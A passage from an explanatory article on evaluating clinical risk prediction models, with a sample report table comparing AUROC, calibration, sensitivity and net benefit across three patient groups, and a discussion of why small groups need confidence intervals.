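Evidence about how models affect patients' health is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Net benefit is calculated from assumed benefits and harms, so it can't replace such trials, but it can show which models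 are worth testing in one.

### A model report table

The table below shows the recommended measures for the two-risk example. It adds group C, which has the same mix of patients as group A but only 60 patients. The threshold is 20%, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Sick patients | 250 | 160 | 15 |
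| AUROC | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.70 (0.58–0.82) |
| Observed cases divided by expected cases | 1.00 (0.90–1.11) | 1.00 (0.87–1.15) | 1.00 (0.65–1.55) |
| Sensitivity | 80% (75–85%) | 50% (42–58%) | 80% (55–93%) |
| False positive rate | 40% (37–43%) | 14% (12–17%) | 40% (27–55%) |
| Net benefit | 0.125 (0.097–0.153) | 0.050 (0.032–0.068) | 0.125 (0.011–0.239) |
| Gain over the best default | 0.063 (0.046–0.079) | 0.050 (0.032–0.068) | 0.063 (−0.006–0.131) |

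A real report would also include a calibration plot, a plot of risk scores for each group, the reason for the threshold, and a description of how doctors determined who was sick. Researchers should choose the groups and measures before they see the results. The table has no row for AUPRC, and none for a fairness gap, since readers can see the values for each group and which is lower.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for other measures but not for net benefit, because under decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected benefit, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. For a small group, the interval still seems worth reporting, since it shows how much the estimate could change with more data.

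Group C shows why, because its results match group A's exactly but are also compatible with a model that misses nearly half of the group's sick patients, underestimates their risk by a third and does slightly more harm than good. Older guidance on testing prediction models recommended at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. Group C has 15, so a hospital that serves many patients from this group should collect more data before it relies on the model for them.
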